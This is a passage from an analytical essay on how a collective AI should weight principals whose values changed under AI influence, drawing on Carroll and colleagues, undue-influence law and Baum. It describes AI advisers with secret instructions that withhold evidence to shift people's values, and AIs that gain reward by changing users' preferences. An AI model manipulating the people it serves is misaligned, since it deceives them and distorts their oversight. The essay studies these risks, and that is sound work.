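The eight seats should therefore move in the original case. They should also move in the version where the company profits, once the members know about the profit and growth supporters have had a chance to look for omissions. If the AI withheld the fish survey, the seats should wait until the eight have seen it and reconsidered, which need not take long. When one AI has talked to everybody, each conversation may be faultless, and holding seats back would penalise people for listening to good arguments.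 The principals would do better to make sure just as many people hear the case for growth before the next review.

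## Compared with what? Old values, no-AI baselines and the risk of freezing values

Holding a seat back favours growth, because the seat still counts for growth until the parliament decides. If the parliament refuses to count a Group 2 member's move to conservation, it continues to treat her as a supporter of growth. But her support for growth may also have come from bad influence. A construction firm may have run a misleading campaign in her town, or her first employer may have dismissed anyone who complained about the river. Unless someone looks into that, the parliament is examining her new value but accepting her old one without checking it.

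### When the old value has a history too

In principle, the tests in the historical accounts apply to old values as well as new ones, since a person can feel alienated from a value she acquired at twenty as easily as from one she acquired last spring. The seat stays with growth if the old value passes and the new one fails. If the reverse is true, the case for moving the seat is stronger than it first looked, because she may be getting free of an earlier bad influence.

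The choice is harder when both the old and the new value fail. Suppose a deceptive campaign won a principal over to growth, and an adviser acting on secret instructions later won her over to conservation. Rejecting conservation and returning to growth are then separate decisions, and her history supports only the first.

There is still an argument for leaving her seat with growth, at least for a while. The principals made their agreement when sixty of them favoured growth, and each side may have given something up to reach it. That is a reason to keep the agreement until there are grounds for changing it, but it doesn't imply that growth is more truly her value. The argument is weaker if the campaign came to light only after the principals had agreed, because the supporters of conservation would have made concessions in response to support for growth that a firm had gained through deceit.

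Examining all hundred founding values would be intrusive and would have no natural end, because whatever she valued before growth has a history too. Quante's presumption that people are autonomous unless someone raises a specific doubt would limit the work, provided the parliament applies it to old and new values alike. Even then, the parliament would probably find fault with AI-influenced changes more often, and so tend to favour the founding weights, because they leave more evidence. An AI adviser leaves transcripts and instructions that an investigator can read, while a campaign from thirty years ago may have left only a few posters.

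### An AI that gains by changing people

Designers of AI systems face a version of this problem when they decide whose judgement an AI should try to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem. Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores whatever the AI does. The paper's model gives each person several, one for each state of mind they could be in. These states can include beliefs and moods as well as values, so the model covers more than the changes that matter for reweighting.

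At each step of the interaction, the AI takes an action that may change the world, the person's state of mind, or both. The person might score the same action very differently in different states of mind, and in this model the designer chooses which score counts.

Whether the AI influenced her also depends on how she would have changed anyway. Carroll and colleagues compare what happens with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing at every step. In their account, the AI influences her if its behaviour changes how likely each possible course of her reward functions is.

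Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he returns to his original values. By his original values, a step with conspiracy theories scores −100 and a step without them scores 10. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, a step with them scores 100 and a step without them scores −100. The designer could tell the AI to maximise the total score, judging each step by the values Bob holds when that step begins.

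| Length of the plan | Total if the AI always does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Bob's original objection counts only once. After that he is pleased with every step, so converting him gives a higher total in any plan of three steps or more. This gives the AI a reason to change what Bob wants even if it has no interest in conspiracy theories.

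The numbers are invented, but Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about a person who can change in only one way and can't change back. An AI that plans far enough ahead will always do better by changing her if her long-run average score after the change would exceed the best it could achieve without the change. The theorem doesn't show how often real people meet that condition, but recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over a long period have roughly the objective the theorem assumes.

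The claim that the AI has served Bob well if he ends up happier assumes that his scores before and after the change are on the same scale. The original Bob could try to protect himself by lowering his score for conspiracy theories to −10,000, but the converted Bob could raise his own score in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

A parliament could create the same incentive by judging its AI on how satisfied the principals currently are. If supporters of conservation were easier to please, perhaps because leaving a marsh alone is cheaper than building a factory, the AI would score better with more of them among the principals.

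### How serving the first values can freeze them

One remedy is to score everything by the values a person had at the start. This would leave the original Bob alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers recorded his values, the AI would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he drifted away from them by chance, it would pull him back. Recording his values again every year might not help, because each time he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

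An AI that serves a person's original values can also change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life, but the AI keeps pushing him because it still judges his life by his old ambition.

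Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what might happen if everyone had an assistant that was slow to update. Each assistant keeps a picture of its user's values based mostly on her past, and talking to it draws her back towards that picture while she tries to adapt to changing circumstances. With a single user and steady change, she lags behind her circumstances by (α + λ)/(λw) steps, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull on her, λ is how fast it updates its picture of her, and w is how fast she learns from experience.

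With the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant exerted no pull. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the lag to 24, so an assistant that keeps up with its user holds her back much less. A slow assistant can be hard to notice because the two continue to agree while both fall behind.

Tomašev and colleagues assume the backward pull, so their model can't show that real assistants have this effect. They also assume that some set of values suits the circumstances best at any time, so in their model a person who resisted a cruel new norm would count as failing to adapt. They acknowledge that such resistance may be morally necessary. Like Freedman's jury, fast updating would also follow manipulated values as readily as any others.

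### When blocking a change is a wrong

Nora Ammann, who judges a change by how far the person could steer it, argues that obstructing legitimate change can be as wrong as causing illegitimate change. A society that arbitrarily kept people from pursuits that might change them would be authoritarian, even if it never instilled a value in anyone. It would subject them to arbitrary power and take away some of their say in who they become. Drawing on John Stuart Mill, Ammann adds that people have often been wrong about what matters, so they have good reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

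The obstruction doesn't have to be deliberate. Ammann builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse", in which measuring a value narrows what people notice. Teachers who track grades closely may gradually stop noticing curiosity, and then they have no way to find out that the grades left something out. AI can make this worse by applying the measure more thoroughly. A human recruiter might read an unusual application and realise that the firm needs a different kind of person, whereas an AI that filters by the firm's existing criteria would discard the application before anyone learned from it.

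A negotiated target is vulnerable in the same way, because it turns people's values into a short list of goals with numbers attached. If the AI measures growth by the number of jobs, even people who support growth may stop asking whether anyone would want those jobs.

Ammann's argument is strongest against an AI that keeps people from changing, and weaker against a parliament that is slow to count a change. A principal whose seat still represents growth for another year can love the river, join a trust and argue for conservation in the meantime. But if the AI spends that year approving factories along the river, she may lose what she has come to value. A long delay can therefore do some of the same harm, so the parliament should treat wrongly refusing to count a change as a real error.

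### Eight objectives and a cautious rule

Scoring an AI by people's current values can encourage it to change people, while scoring it by their first values can freeze those values. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find weaknesses in all of them.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at each step | It can pay to change her, as with Bob |
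| Final reward | Her values at the end | It can pay to convert Bob even in a one-step plan |
| Initial reward | Her values at the start | It can freeze her values, or change them and disregard the result |
| Natural shifts reward | The values she would have had if the AI had done nothing | It gives up on AI helping her improve them, and still pushes the poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her current values, provided the AI leaves their natural course unchanged | The AI may be able to do very little |
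| Myopic reward | Her current values, looking one step ahead | Clickbait can still pay, and the AI can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values she could come to hold | Often only inaction is acceptable |

The last objective depends on what Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if its expected total reward is at least as high as that of inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. If several policies qualify, the AI chooses one that can't be improved under one reward function without doing worse under another. This would allow much teaching and therapy, as long as people would approve of it both as they were and as they might become, and nobody would first have to settle which kinds of influence are legitimate.

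The difficulty is that the values a person holds in any one possible state of mind can rule out a plan. By Bob's original values, showing him a conspiracy theory scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10, so any plan that includes showing him one fails. That seems right for Bob, but the same rule also forbids an AI personal trainer from nudging Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on the sofa. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Her scores while tired are the same as Bob's, but many people would want the AI to nudge her.

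No general formula that uses only the scores can treat Bob and Diana differently. The hundred principals have set aside questions of merit, such as whether exercise is good for people and conspiracy theories are bad for them. To separate the two cases, they have to look at how each change came about, which the scores don't record.

Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes the test, so the rule would often recommend it. Inaction isn't neutral for a parliament with a working AI either, because if the AI refuses to consider any new project, the town stays as it is, and that may suit one side better than the other.

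Unambiguous desirability generalises a test that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for nudges. Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew pointed out that a manipulative nudge could produce that judgement, so he proposed that people must approve both before and after. For the twenty principals, the result depends on what they have to approve. If they have to approve the outcome, almost every change is excluded, since few growth supporters would agree in advance to switch sides. If they only have to approve the method, Group 1 can pass, since many people would welcome an open debate that might change their minds. Group 2 would almost certainly still fail, because hardly anyone would agree to an adviser with secret instructions.

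### What would have happened without AI?

An AI that does nothing is easy to define in a model, but much harder to define in a town where people use AI to read the news, write letters and plan their week. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers who study social media have the same trouble with feeds. These researchers have compared feeds with chronological posts, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all, and each comparison answers a different question about what the feed did.

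Ordinary AI use may also change people's later choices. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. AI support was better than human support only among people who had chosen AI, but talking to the AI made people more willing to choose AI in future, whether or not they had chosen it at first. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

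A preference about whom to confide in differs from a commitment to growth or conservation, but it could still affect which values people form later, because an AI can most easily influence the people who confide in it. Anyone estimating what Group 2 would have valued without AI therefore has to imagine different friendships and habits as well as different advice.

The parliament can avoid most of this by asking only how a person's values would have developed without the influence being judged, with the rest of her life unchanged. For Group 2, the natural baseline is the same adviser without the secret instructions. For Group 3, it is the same planning system with the projects still open. For Group 1, it might be a public debate on the same subject. None of these baselines requires reconstructing a world without AI.

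This narrower baseline misses any influence that all AI systems share. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, for instance, comparing one of the three chatbots with another would have revealed very little of the shift they had in common. The parliament would occasionally need a broader comparison, perhaps with people who rarely use AI, though such people may differ in other ways too.

A baseline can also shift gradually if it is updated at every review. Suppose an AI moves three of the sixty growth supporters to conservation every year, and each annual review compares the principals' values only with those recorded at the previous one. No review finds more than three changes, but after five years growth has lost fifteen supporters and its majority. Keeping the founding records would reveal all fifteen changes, but not how many the principals would have made anyway.

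### Predictors that shape what they predict

A parliament might ask an AI to forecast what its principals would have come to value on their own. Ammann's account of predictors suggests caution, because some predictors can influence what they predict. A weather forecast doesn't affect the rain, so a forecaster can improve only by understanding the weather better. A recommender can improve by learning what people like, but also by making their tastes easier to predict. For example, an assistant that guesses what someone wants for dinner might become more accurate by narrowing their tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries. Ammann uses the term "performative power" for a company's ability to change a population through its algorithm.

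Prediction alone doesn't always make people more predictable. A system optimized only for the next click isn't designed to have that effect, and clickbait may even make people's habits more erratic. The pressure Ammann describes also comes from companies that profit when they can anticipate their customers. But a forecast made for a parliament could have a similar effect without any profit. If the AI predicted that a principal would have kept favoring growth, and the parliament weighted her seat accordingly, the AI would keep building what growth's supporters want. She might then adapt to the result, which would make the forecast seem correct.

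### How much people change anyway

Any baseline has to allow for changes that no AI produced. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, 6 to 20 per cent of answers changed, which gives some idea of how common such changes can be. The researchers mixed the repeated pairs into sessions of 60 choices and showed the details in a new order each time to make it harder for people to remember their earlier answers.

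Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of this instability. People who weighed more facts about the patients or took longer to decide gave less stable answers. Estimates of how much weight each person gave to each fact, based on their choices, also agreed less when more time passed between sessions. AI models trained on people's choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers were less stable, depending on the model. For the group with the least stable answers, errors usually increased as the training data got older.

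If each of the hundred principals had a 10 per cent chance of changing their answer without anyone's influence, about six growth supporters and four conservation supporters would switch, and the count would go from 60–40 to 58–42. At 20 per cent it would be 56–44. Such switching moves people in both directions, and it narrows a majority but doesn't reverse it. At a 10 per cent rate, the chance that none of the forty conservation supporters would switch is about 1.5 per cent (0.9⁴⁰). Noise is therefore a poor explanation when twenty people move one way and nobody moves the other way.

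The study lasted only days, and its participants were laypeople answering questions about decisions they would never have to make, so the rate among the principals could be quite different. People may change much more over several years.

### Weighing earlier and later selves

So far the parliament has been choosing between an old value and a new one. Pettigrew suggests that a person facing a choice that will change her should give weight to both. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), an Open for Debate blog post based on a book of the same name, Pettigrew describes trying to decide whether to adopt a child. Someone who doesn't much want to be a parent may know that having a child would make them value parenthood above almost everything else. Pettigrew proposes treating the person as a collective of past, present and future selves, in which the present self decides for the others. It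 owes future selves some weight because they will live with the results, and it may also owe some to past selves if they made sacrifices for it.

Suppose that staying childless scores 6 by someone's present values, and that those values wouldn't change if they stayed childless. Becoming a parent scores 2 by their present values and 10 by the values they would acquire. If we leave out past selves and give the later self weight v, becoming a parent is worth 2(1 − v) + 10v, which is more than 6 when v is above one half. Pettigrew doesn't fix the exact weights, so two reasonable people with these scores could choose differently.

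A parliament could borrow the idea by splitting a principal's weight between her old value and her new one when she changes. This would soften sudden swings without freezing anyone's values. But it would also give some weight to values that a manipulator had produced, so whoever instructed Group 2's adviser would still gain something. And the debt a person owes her earlier self concerns only her own life. The other principals made no separate bargain with that earlier self, and they may ask why her gratitude to it should affect their share of the AI.

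### Governing the course of change

Kanwal and Tran propose a different approach, which they call Constructive Alignment. They think AI will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should govern the whole course of the change and stop looking for one moment whose preferences are correct. The AI would still try to improve people's lives, but only within five limits:

- Inner coherence: it shouldn't set a person's short-term wants and lasting values too far against each other.
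- Reflective endorsement: she shouldn't look back at the end and seriously regret the course her life took.
- Bounded influence: her preferences shouldn't move too far from a chosen baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the factual errors that shape her preferences shouldn't grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Under these limits, a change can be objectionable for reasons besides its size. Group 2's adviser would breach epistemic integrity if its omission of evidence gave its users false beliefs about the river. Group 3's planning system arguably failed to keep options open. Reflective endorsement is a weaker protection on its own, because it relies on the values a person ends up with, which a manipulator may have supplied.

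Bounded influence depends most directly on the baseline. It limits the gap, at each step, between the preferences expected with the AI and those expected under the baseline. No single gap may exceed a limit δ, and the gaps must add up to no more than a budget B. On a hundred-point scale of support for conservation, measured monthly, an AI that raised someone's support by 5 points for twelve months would use 60 points of the budget. One that raised it by 20 points for two months would use only 40. The budget therefore counts how long a shift lasts as well as its size. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but their definition limits the size of the gap at each step, so the gap could reach δ in a single step.

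A budget for influence can also penalise good teaching. Group 1's AI moved eight people from one side to the other by open argument, which is a large shift even if the method was fair. Kanwal and Tran allow for this by letting the baseline vary with the setting, so one might compare an AI tutor with a human tutor. An open public debate about the river might also have moved many of the eight, in which case the gap between the AI's effect and that baseline would be small.

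Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when people's existing preferences involve harm such as discrimination, addiction or violence. Leaving those preferences on their present course could do more damage than changing them. But someone then has to decide which preferences are harmful, which reopens the question of merit the principals had put aside. The principals can probably avoid that question when the choice is between growth and conservation. They will still disagree about the baseline once they can see who gains, because growth's supporters will prefer to measure from the founding and conservation's supporters from last year. They would do better to choose the baseline when they first negotiate the target, before either side knows which choice will favour it.

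## From a verdict on history to a weight

Suppose the parliament investigates the twenty changes and concludes that Group 1's eight were legitimate and the twelve in Groups 2 and 3 were not. It still has to decide what to do with those twelve seats. A finding that someone came to value conservation in the wrong way shows neither that she values growth nor that she should have no say.

### Four ways to count twelve seats

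The parliament could let the twelve changes count anyway and deal separately with whoever caused them. It could also return the seats to growth, split each seat equally between the old value and the new one, or leave the seats empty.

| What happens to the twelve seats | Growth | Conservation | Majority | Plan with the highest weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They follow the new value | 40 | 60 | Conservation | Nature reserve (6.0) |
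| They return to the old value | 52 | 48 | Growth | Mixed plan (5.5) |
| Each is split in half | 46 | 54 | Conservation | Mixed plan (5.5) |
| They stand empty | 40 (45.5%) | 48 (54.5%) | Conservation | Mixed plan (5.5) |

The last column uses the three plans from the weighted-sum example: an industrial park worth 10 to supporters of growth and 0 to supporters of conservation, a nature reserve worth the reverse, and a mixed plan worth 5.5 to both groups.

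If the majority decides everything, the remedy matters as much as the verdict, because growth wins only if it gets the seats back. But if the AI divides a budget of $100 million in proportion to seats, growth's share varies only between $40 million and $52 million, and splitting the seats instead of emptying them changes it by about half a million. With weighted scores, the mixed plan wins unless the seats follow the new value, though the reserve comes very close when the seats are left empty. The principals can therefore lower the stakes of any verdict by dividing what they can, such as a budget, though they can't do this with the town's only factory site.

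Returning a seat to growth makes it represent a goal its holder no longer has. Leaving it empty avoids that but takes the vote away from the people who have a grievance. Splitting it is hard to defend after a firm verdict, because half the seat still goes to a value the panel has said should not count.

Splitting makes more sense when the panel is unsure. Suppose it puts the probability that a change was illegitimate at 0.9 for each member of Group 2, 0.5 for Group 3 and 0.05 for Group 1, and leaves that fraction of each seat with growth. Growth then holds 40 + 5.4 + 3 + 0.4 = 48.8 seats. New evidence moves part of a seat at a time, so the panel needn't pretend to be certain. But that evidence can still decide the majority. If the panel raised its figure for Group 3 to 0.75, growth would hold 50.3 seats.

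### When the panel makes mistakes

A panel that must answer yes or no will sometimes be wrong. Let s be the share of illegitimate changes it catches, and f the share of legitimate changes it wrongly flags. If every flagged seat returns to growth, growth holds 40 + 12s + 8f seats on average.

With f = 0.1, growth keeps its majority only if s exceeds about 0.77. A panel that caught three-quarters of the illegitimate changes and wrongly flagged a tenth of the legitimate ones would be performing respectably, but it would leave growth with 49.8 seats and no majority. That is the wrong result if returning the twelve seats was the right remedy.

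A worse panel could produce the same majority as the perfect one. If it wrongly flagged half the legitimate changes, it would need to catch only slightly more than half the illegitimate ones. It could even ignore the evidence and flag 51 per cent of all changes at random, which would give growth 50.2 seats on average. This happens because all twenty people moved from growth to conservation, so each false alarm helps growth and can offset an illegitimate change that the panel misses. If some people had moved the other way, false alarms about them would have helped conservation.

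How far to trust a flag also depends on how common illegitimate changes are. If twelve of the twenty changes were illegitimate, a panel with s = 0.77 and f = 0.1 would be right about roughly 92 per cent of the changes it flagged. If only two were, the same panel would be wrong about more than half of them. A parliament that opened an inquiry into every change would be closer to the second case.

The milder remedies limit the damage from a mistake by the panel. If flagged seats are left empty, conservation can't fall below 40 seats, level with growth. If the parliament splits them, growth can't rise above 50. Under either remedy, the panel's verdict can't give growth a majority, whether it is right or wrong.

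### Filtering preferences before adding them up

Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about whether some preferences should be discounted, and discounting a changed value is one case of this. *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 1995) starts from the problem that judging policies only by how well they satisfy people's wants seems to count a sadist's satisfaction as much as a starving person's meal. The usual answer is to give people rights, which rule out certain results whatever the majority wants. Goodin would rather not count some preferences in the first place. In Goodin's view, a state that weighs a wish to humiliate people has already shown them disrespect, even if rights then stop it from acting on the wish.

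Nobody thinks that caring about rivers is degrading, so this argument doesn't apply to the twelve. But Goodin also looks to people's own wider preferences for reasons to discount a preference, and one of these reasons fits the parliament well. People may each agree to give up a meddlesome preference if everyone else does the same. The hundred principals could likewise agree that none of them will gain weight from values secretly planted in the others. A growth supporter and a conservation supporter both have reason to agree to this before they know which side would benefit from breaking the agreement.

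Harsanyi, the economist behind the weighted sum, proposed a different filter in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. He counts only a person's true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind, and not the manifest preferences that show in her behaviour. For a member of Group 2, the filter would replace her present answer with the one she would give after reading the evidence that the adviser withheld. That answer might well be conservation, so Harsanyi's filter does not support automatically returning her seat to growth.

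Some preferences should not count even if they are true ones. Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice, but adds that a malicious person remains a member of the moral community, even though the hostile part of his personality has no say. Whether we can disregard part of a person without disregarding the whole person depends on how many of her other preferences are relevant to the decision. In a parliament with only two goals, growth and conservation, disregarding a principal's view of them leaves her with no say. If the target also covered schools, roads and care for the elderly, she could keep her full say on those.

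Other filters sort preferences by what they are about. In *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Mori (2026) assumes that society defers to each person whenever only that person's outcome is at stake. If people's concern for their own lives is also separable from their concern for other people's, society must maximise a weighted sum of what people want for themselves, and their views about others can affect only the weights. This would exclude many meddlesome preferences, however they arose. It helps less with preferences about a river, because saving or damaging the river changes everyone's surroundings at once, and few choices about it affect only one person.

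It also leaves the weights open to manipulation. Mori proposes setting the ratio between two people's weights at the geometric mean of the ratios the principals would choose. Suppose three of four principals would weigh Ann and Ben equally, and an adviser secretly persuades the fourth to count Ann sixteen times as much as Ben. Ann's weight becomes twice Ben's, since the fourth root of 16 is 2.

The principals could instead correct one another. Segal and Zhou (2026), in *Aggregating Wrong Preferences*, consider people who don't want to combine their preferences with ones they regard as wrong. In one of the paper's two methods, society first combines everyone's views about each person's preferences, and then combines the corrected results. A crude version for the parliament would let the other 88 principals vote on each disputed seat and divide it in proportion to the votes. If everyone voted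 for their own side, growth would get 40/88 of each disputed seat and finish with 45.5 seats in all. That is the same share it has when the disputed seats are left empty, so a partisan vote would add work without changing the result.

People also filter their own preferences when they decide things together. Goodin cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because community interests came to matter more during the discussion. Open debate like this may filter out selfish reasons, but it would do little about Group 2, whose adviser gave them a public-spirited value that they could defend in any meeting.

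### The objection from equal respect

Any filter is open to the complaint that it treats some people's views as inferior. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that Harsanyi's exclusions make the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty. A principle from *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism* (2023) can strengthen the complaint: people's views about what they should decide collectively have equal normative authority. If so, a panel that overrules a sincere, competent adult because of how she came to her opinion seems to put itself above her.

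The same principle can be used against whoever instructed Group 2's adviser. If that person is a principal, they now have, in effect, seven seats instead of one. Growth's supporters, who have one each, can fairly object that counting the six changes is what violates equality. This objection doesn't apply to Group 3, because nobody used the planning system to multiply their own vote. Equal authority therefore gives Group 3's members a stronger claim to be taken at their word.

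Respect for persons can also favour looking at a value's history. Valdman (2007), in *Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences*, argues that the state has some obligation to help citizens satisfy their autonomous preferences, because doing so is part of respecting them as persons, and that whatever makes a preference autonomous also makes it worthy of respect. On that view, a parliament can respect a principal without giving weight to a value that isn't autonomous. It doesn't follow that the parliament may give the weight to growth instead. That would go further than declining to act on what she says, because it would announce that she supports something she has given up. Equal respect therefore counts most against permanently returning a seat to a value she has given up, and least against asking her to decide again with the facts in front of her.

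### Who has to prove what

English courts have long had to judge how people came to want something. The doctrine of undue influence lets them undo a gift or contract that someone obtained by improper pressure or by abusing another person's trust. In 1807 the judge Lord Eldon said the issue was "how the intention was produced", and courts still quote the phrase.

The leading modern case is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001). It combined eight appeals involving women who had put up their share of the family home as security for the debts of a husband or his company, and later said that he had unduly influenced them. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the judges supported, began with the ordinary rule that whoever alleges a wrong must prove it. But if the complainant proves two facts, the court may infer undue influence unless the other party produces evidence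 against it. First, she must have placed trust and confidence in the other party, or he must have gained ascendancy over her. Second, the transaction must call for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship don't readily account for it.

An 1881 case that Lord Nicholls cites shows how this works. A father short of money got his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance to pay his mortgage debts. There was no direct evidence that he had pressed them, but the circumstances were enough to require an answer from him. He never came to court, and the children won.

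In some relationships, including parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, the law presumes influence and allows no argument about it. But it doesn't presume that anyone abused that influence. Lord Nicholls thought the law would deserve ridicule if it treated every birthday present from a child to a parent as suspect. Something about the gift must look wrong before the law presumes abuse, and the worse the bargain is for the vulnerable person, the stronger the explanation must be. Marriage is not one of these relationships because there is nothing odd about a wife giving her husband a large benefit.

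Independent advice is evidence but doesn't settle the matter, because a person may understand exactly what she is giving away and still be acting under someone else's influence. According to the Estates Gazette, the solicitor's task after Etridge is normally to try to make sure that the wife understands the transaction, and advice need not amount to approval.

The rule for wills is stricter. In English law, a person who claims that undue influence produced a will has traditionally had to prove coercion, and a close relationship with the beneficiary does not create a presumption of undue influence. People expect those who love them to hope for a legacy and even to ask for one. Courts, however, examine a will more closely if a beneficiary helped to prepare it.

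### Does the rule transfer to AI advisers?

Group 2 fits the Etridge pattern quite well. Its members confided in the adviser, so the trust condition is met. It is harder to say whether their change calls for an explanation, because people do change their minds about rivers. A single convert needs no special explanation, but a cluster may. Suppose ten growth supporters used the adviser, and each had a 10 per cent chance of switching for unrelated reasons. The chance that six or more would switch is about 1 in 7,000. Such a cluster wouldn't prove manipulation, since a good teacher could also persuade six people out of ten, but it would be a reason to ask what the adviser had been telling them.

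The answer is in the adviser's instructions and transcripts, which its operator holds and the complainants have never seen. Making the operator produce them is the most useful thing the parliament could borrow from Etridge, but the duty would need its own penalty, such as a fine or the loss of the right to advise principals. The father in the 1881 case lost the benefit of the pledge by staying away. An AI company may have nothing to lose if six seats return to growth, and one that prefers growth would gain by withholding its records.

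It also matters who complains. In Etridge it was the wives, who were allegedly influenced. The members of Group 2 are content, and the complaint would come from growth's supporters. That is more like a dispute over a will, in which disappointed relatives say that the dead person's wishes were not really hers. The law requires the complainant to prove more in those disputes, but partly because nobody can ask the dead what they wanted, and the parliament can ask all six.

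Supporters of conservation who knew nothing about the instructions might object that they are losing seats for somebody else's misconduct. The banks in Etridge were in a similar position, since the alleged wrongdoer was the husband, and the House of Lords wanted lenders to be able to rely on a wife's signature if they had followed clear minimum procedures. But the banks had lent money relying on the signature. Conservation's supporters gave nothing for the six seats, so they have a weaker claim to keep them.

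A rule built to catch abuse fits Group 3 badly. The planning system arguably had ascendancy over the group's members, but it proposed nothing to them and did not exploit their trust. The rule would therefore clear all six changes without addressing whether the members had adapted. Reopening the projects is a better test for this group than any burden of proof.

It seems right to add AI systems to the protected class, alongside solicitors and doctors, if they invite people to confide in them and then advise those people on their affairs. Proving trust person by person would mean reading a lot of private conversations. Including search tools seems excessive. Even for AI advisers in the class, the parliament should have to point to something that calls for an explanation. Otherwise every user of a popular assistant would be under suspicion, and Quante's presumption of autonomy would have very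 little force.

The remedy fits this case better than the parliament might expect. When a court sets aside a gift, the property goes back to the giver, who can give it away again the next day. For Group 2, this leads to the same suspension as the medical consent analogy, in which each seat stays with growth only until its member has decided again.

### Reasons to shape values and reasons to cry foul

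Once values carry weight, people have a motive to change other people's values. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, classifies the ways to bias an AI that follows society's combined values. Someone can change who counts as a member of society, what values the members hold or appear to hold, or how the system combines those values. Baum's examples range from loaded survey questions to the extreme case of a country that loses the race to build such an AI and then kills the winner's population so that only its own people's values remain.

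Voting theory offers little protection here. The standard problem it addresses is tactical voting, in which people misreport what they want, but all six members of Group 2 report their values truthfully. Even for tactical voting, Baum notes that under common conditions no voting system can remove the temptation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count bad incentives among the reasons not to make AI maximise people's combined preferences at all. An AI judged by satisfaction may acquire the same motive as a human schemer.

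The motive is not bad in itself. Baum's definition of manipulation is broad enough to include teaching ethics, and any system that counts people's views rewards those who persuade them. The parliament wants to keep the reward for Group 1's kind of persuasion and remove it for Group 2's, but the remedy it chose both helps and hinders that aim.

When one principal changes sides, the gap between the sides moves by two seats, because one side loses a seat and the other gains it. Returning the seat to the old value undoes the whole shift, while splitting or emptying it undoes half. If the chance of detection is s, someone who secretly converts a principal can expect to shift the gap by 2(1 − s) seats if the parliament returns detected seats, and by 2 − s if it splits or empties them. With s = 0.75, the expected shifts are 0.5 and 1.25 seats.

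So returning seats deters manipulators best, but it also rewards false accusers most, because a successful false accusation against a legitimate convert moves the gap by two seats under that rule and by only one under the others. Every way of dividing the convert's seat has this trade-off, since the remedy takes as much from an innocent influencer's side as from a guilty one's.

Penalties that fall on the wrongdoer do avoid this problem. The parliament could fine whoever gave the secret instructions or suspend that person's seat, and could do the same to an accuser who invents evidence. These penalties work only if the parliament can find the culprit and the culprit has something to lose. A foreign company with no seat and no local assets would worry more about losing the twelve converts than about a fine or suspension.

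A less obvious danger is deliberate contamination. Growth's supporters might see that an honest adviser is winning people over to conservation, secretly add an instruction to favour conservation, and expose it later. If any trace of manipulation voids a change, they would recover every seat. According to *Undue Influence* (2002), a note in a Singapore law journal, the English Court of Appeal held after Etridge that a complainant need not prove that she would have acted differently but for the influence. That rule is fair to a woman trying to save her home from a man who abused her trust, but in a contest between rivals for seats it would make it far too easy to void a change through contamination. The accusers should at least have to show that the hidden instruction changed what the adviser told people.

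The parliament can also make accusations less partisan by hiding whom they help. An investigator could give the panel the adviser's instructions, its omissions and a record of its tactics, with the two goals replaced by letters. The panel would often guess from the subject matter which goal was which, but it could rule on secrecy and withheld evidence without knowing.

### Rules in advance, outside judges and delay

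The principals can't leave the standard to the parliament after the changes have happened. Baum argues that a standard for telling good manipulation from bad can't come from society's combined values, because it helps to determine what those combined values are. The hundred principals face the same circularity, since the result depends on which seats the parliament uses. The growth side has 60 votes to reject the twenty changes under the founding seats, while the conservation side has 60 votes to accept them under the present ones.

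Agreeing on the rules at the founding, along with the baseline, avoids the circularity. The rules could require advisers to keep their instructions on record, say what triggers an inquiry and fix the remedy. But nobody can foresee every method of influence. The judges in Etridge declined to give a precise definition of undue influence because people acquire and use influence in too many ways. Courts are still working out the doctrine after more than two centuries of cases, and *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) had to be updated when the UK Supreme Court returned to the subject that June. People would mostly use a detailed list of banned techniques to learn which ones to avoid.

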